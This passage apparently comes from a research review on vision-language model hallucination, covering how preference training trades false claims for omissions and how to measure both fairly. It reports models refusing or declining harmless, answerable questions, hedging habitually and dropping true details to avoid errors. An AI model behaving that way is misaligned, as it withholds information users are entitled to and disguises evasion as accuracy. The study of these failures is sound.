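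Lee's finding applies only to objects. The study excludes attributes and relations, and it covers a single base model from 2023 with one prompt.

Attributes could be even easier to lose than objects. To avoid a false object, a model has to leave out the mug, but it can avoid a false material by writing "mug" instead of "ceramic mug". Object recall wouldn't change, and restoring missing objects wouldn't restore the material.

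The closest evidence on attributes comes from *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trained a captioning version of Qwen3-VL-32B using reinforcement learning instead of DPO, with rewards from a Gemini model. When Gemini gave each caption a single overall score without seeing a reference caption, hallucinations fell quickly, but captions became much shorter and left out more facts. F1 scores fell from 71.0 to 67.8 for colour and from 44.1 to 31.1 for the number of objects. These scores combine wrong answers with missing ones, and the test has no category for materials, so the colour result is only suggestive.

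The same researchers then had Gemini list individual differences between the caption and a reference, check each against the image, and penalise false claims and omissions separately. Penalising severe errors more heavily led to fewer hallucinations but more missing facts. Captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts with equal penalties, compared with 1.32 and 0.92 with the strongest weighting of severe errors.

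Training can reduce hallucination without making descriptions less detailed if it also rewards detail directly. *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng et al., 2025) split LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions into small factual claims and rewarded the share that were true, the number of claims, or both. On the paper's own test, which combines accuracy with coverage, the model scored 24.5 before training. Rewarding only accuracy raised this to 25.2 and rewarding only quantity lowered it to 10.0, but rewarding both raised it to 34.5. With both rewards, the share of descriptions containing a hallucinated object also fell from 47.8% to 5.1%.

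A coverage measure for attributes also has to check which object each attribute belongs to. *SC-Captioner* (2025) criticises an earlier metric that ignores this. Such a metric would give a full score to the caption "a ceramic mug beside a plastic lamp" when the mug is plastic and the lamp is ceramic.

### Comparing answers of different lengths

Researchers often compare models at equal length because longer descriptions have more room for errors, but matching length doesn't control for how many objects the descriptions cover. In Lee's results, stopping the untrained model at the trained models' word counts reproduced only 0% to 24% of their gains, far less than stopping it at the same recall. RLAIF-V writes slightly more than the untrained model but names fewer objects, so a comparison at equal length would miss its loss of coverage.

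Researchers also need to measure omissions and false claims separately. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against measuring hallucination with a judge that only checks whether a caption mentions a given item, such as a stain, because wordy models would look more truthful just by mentioning more. The paper uses that judge for recall and a separate one for precision.

A fair comparison on materials would match the models on the share of visible materials they name correctly, then count the materials each one names that aren't there. Word counts would still be worth reporting, since readers care about length, but they can't replace this comparison.

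Yes/no tests need a similar control. On the hardest version of POPE, Lee's figures imply that RLAIF-V lowered the false-positive rate from 8.8% to 2.9% but raised the share of real objects the model denied from 21.0% to 33.7%. Lee shifted the untrained model's threshold for answering "yes" until it did so as often as each trained model. Its accuracy was always within 0.8 points of the trained model's, and the two gave the same answer to at least 94% of the questions. For these models, most of the change on POPE came from a different threshold.

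### Declining to answer

Saying "I can't tell what the mug is made of" is different from omitting the material or denying it. Declining to answer is right if the mug is a small white shape in the background, but evasive if a moulding seam clearly shows that it's plastic. A high rate of declining doesn't show whether the model is right to decline. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA correctly declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but it also labelled almost every answerable question as unanswerable.

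Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, found that models also decline for reasons unrelated to the image. They asked three small models harmless questions that the pictures could not answer. An irrelevant instruction to refuse dangerous requests made InternVL3-2B refuse 10 to 13 percentage points more often. Preference training increased refusals substantially, but some responses combined a refusal with an attempted answer. A test that searches for "I can't tell" would wrongly count a response such as "I can't tell what the mug is made of, but it's ceramic" as a refusal.

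A test can separate good judgement from evasion by asking "What is the mug made of?" about two photographs of the same plastic mug, one showing the seam and one taken from too far away. The model passes only if it says "plastic" for the first and declines for the second. *Dr. No* (2026) uses MM-UPD, a benchmark that scores pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions this way. The score is called dual accuracy, and like the paired scores described earlier, it is zero for a model that always declines or always answers. On 100 such pairs, a model that gets 85 of the close-ups right and declines 80 of the distant views must pass between 65 and 80 pairs.

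Even with paired examples, a model can learn when to decline from clues other than whether the attribute is visible. A classifier trained by He and Chen predicted from the text alone whether MM-UPD's questions were answerable, and it was right about 90% of the time. Using the same question for both photographs removes that clue, but the model could learn to decline whenever an object is far away. Asking for the mug's colour, which is still visible in the distant photograph, would catch this.

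Hedging can also be evasive. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* sensibly counts "possibly plastic" as an error when the image supports a definite answer. A second penalty applies when a caption contains too many phrases such as "might be", whether or not the image justifies them. This discourages habitual hedging, but it could also penalise a caption that is rightly uncertain about many properties the image doesn't reveal.

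### Effects on general visual ability

Preference training doesn't consistently harm general ability. Lee found no significant change on MMStar for any of the four models. Ye and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on data from HA-DPO, POVID, CSR and RLAIF-V. Its scores fell by 0.1 to 2.1 points on MMBench, another general test, but rose by 0.4 to 2.3 on MMStar.

Some losses are larger, such as the eight-point drop on SEED-Bench described earlier, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on easy pairs. Supervised training can cause similar losses. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, fine-tuning on generated captions lowered the average on five general tests from 66.9 to 58.2. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the original model raised the average slightly, to 67.5.

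The evidence against methods that change only how a model writes its answer is more consistent. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) applied six such methods to three older models. Fine-grained perception improved by more than one point in only two of the 18 combinations and got worse in most. Methods with less hallucination also tended to produce less informative descriptions. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) describes an exception, a method that reduced hallucination without reducing coverage.

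### When fewer claims are better

Someone who can't check a description may reasonably prefer one that makes fewer but more accurate claims. *SceneScout* (2025) tested an AI system that describes street-level photographs to blind users. About 72% of its descriptions were accurate, and the researchers concluded that users who didn't know the area would be unlikely to notice many of the errors. Asking for short descriptions didn't reliably avoid errors. Sentences in short descriptions contained errors more often, partly because each sentence included more information.

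How much caution is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. If a true material is worth one unit to the user and a false one costs $c$, the model should name a material only when its probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If one error does as much harm as nine correct answers do good, the model should be at least 90% sure before it answers. In the 100-mug example, training removed 17 false mentions of a material and 33 true ones, so it was worthwhile if a false mention does more than about twice as much harm as a true one does good. That could well hold for someone choosing a mug to microwave, but probably not for someone cataloguing a kitchen.

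Preference training sets one level of caution for all users. If the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, developers could instead keep the version that gives more detail and let each user choose how confident it must be before it states an attribute. Omitting an object's material can also mislead, because a reader who sees only "a mug" may assume it is ceramic.
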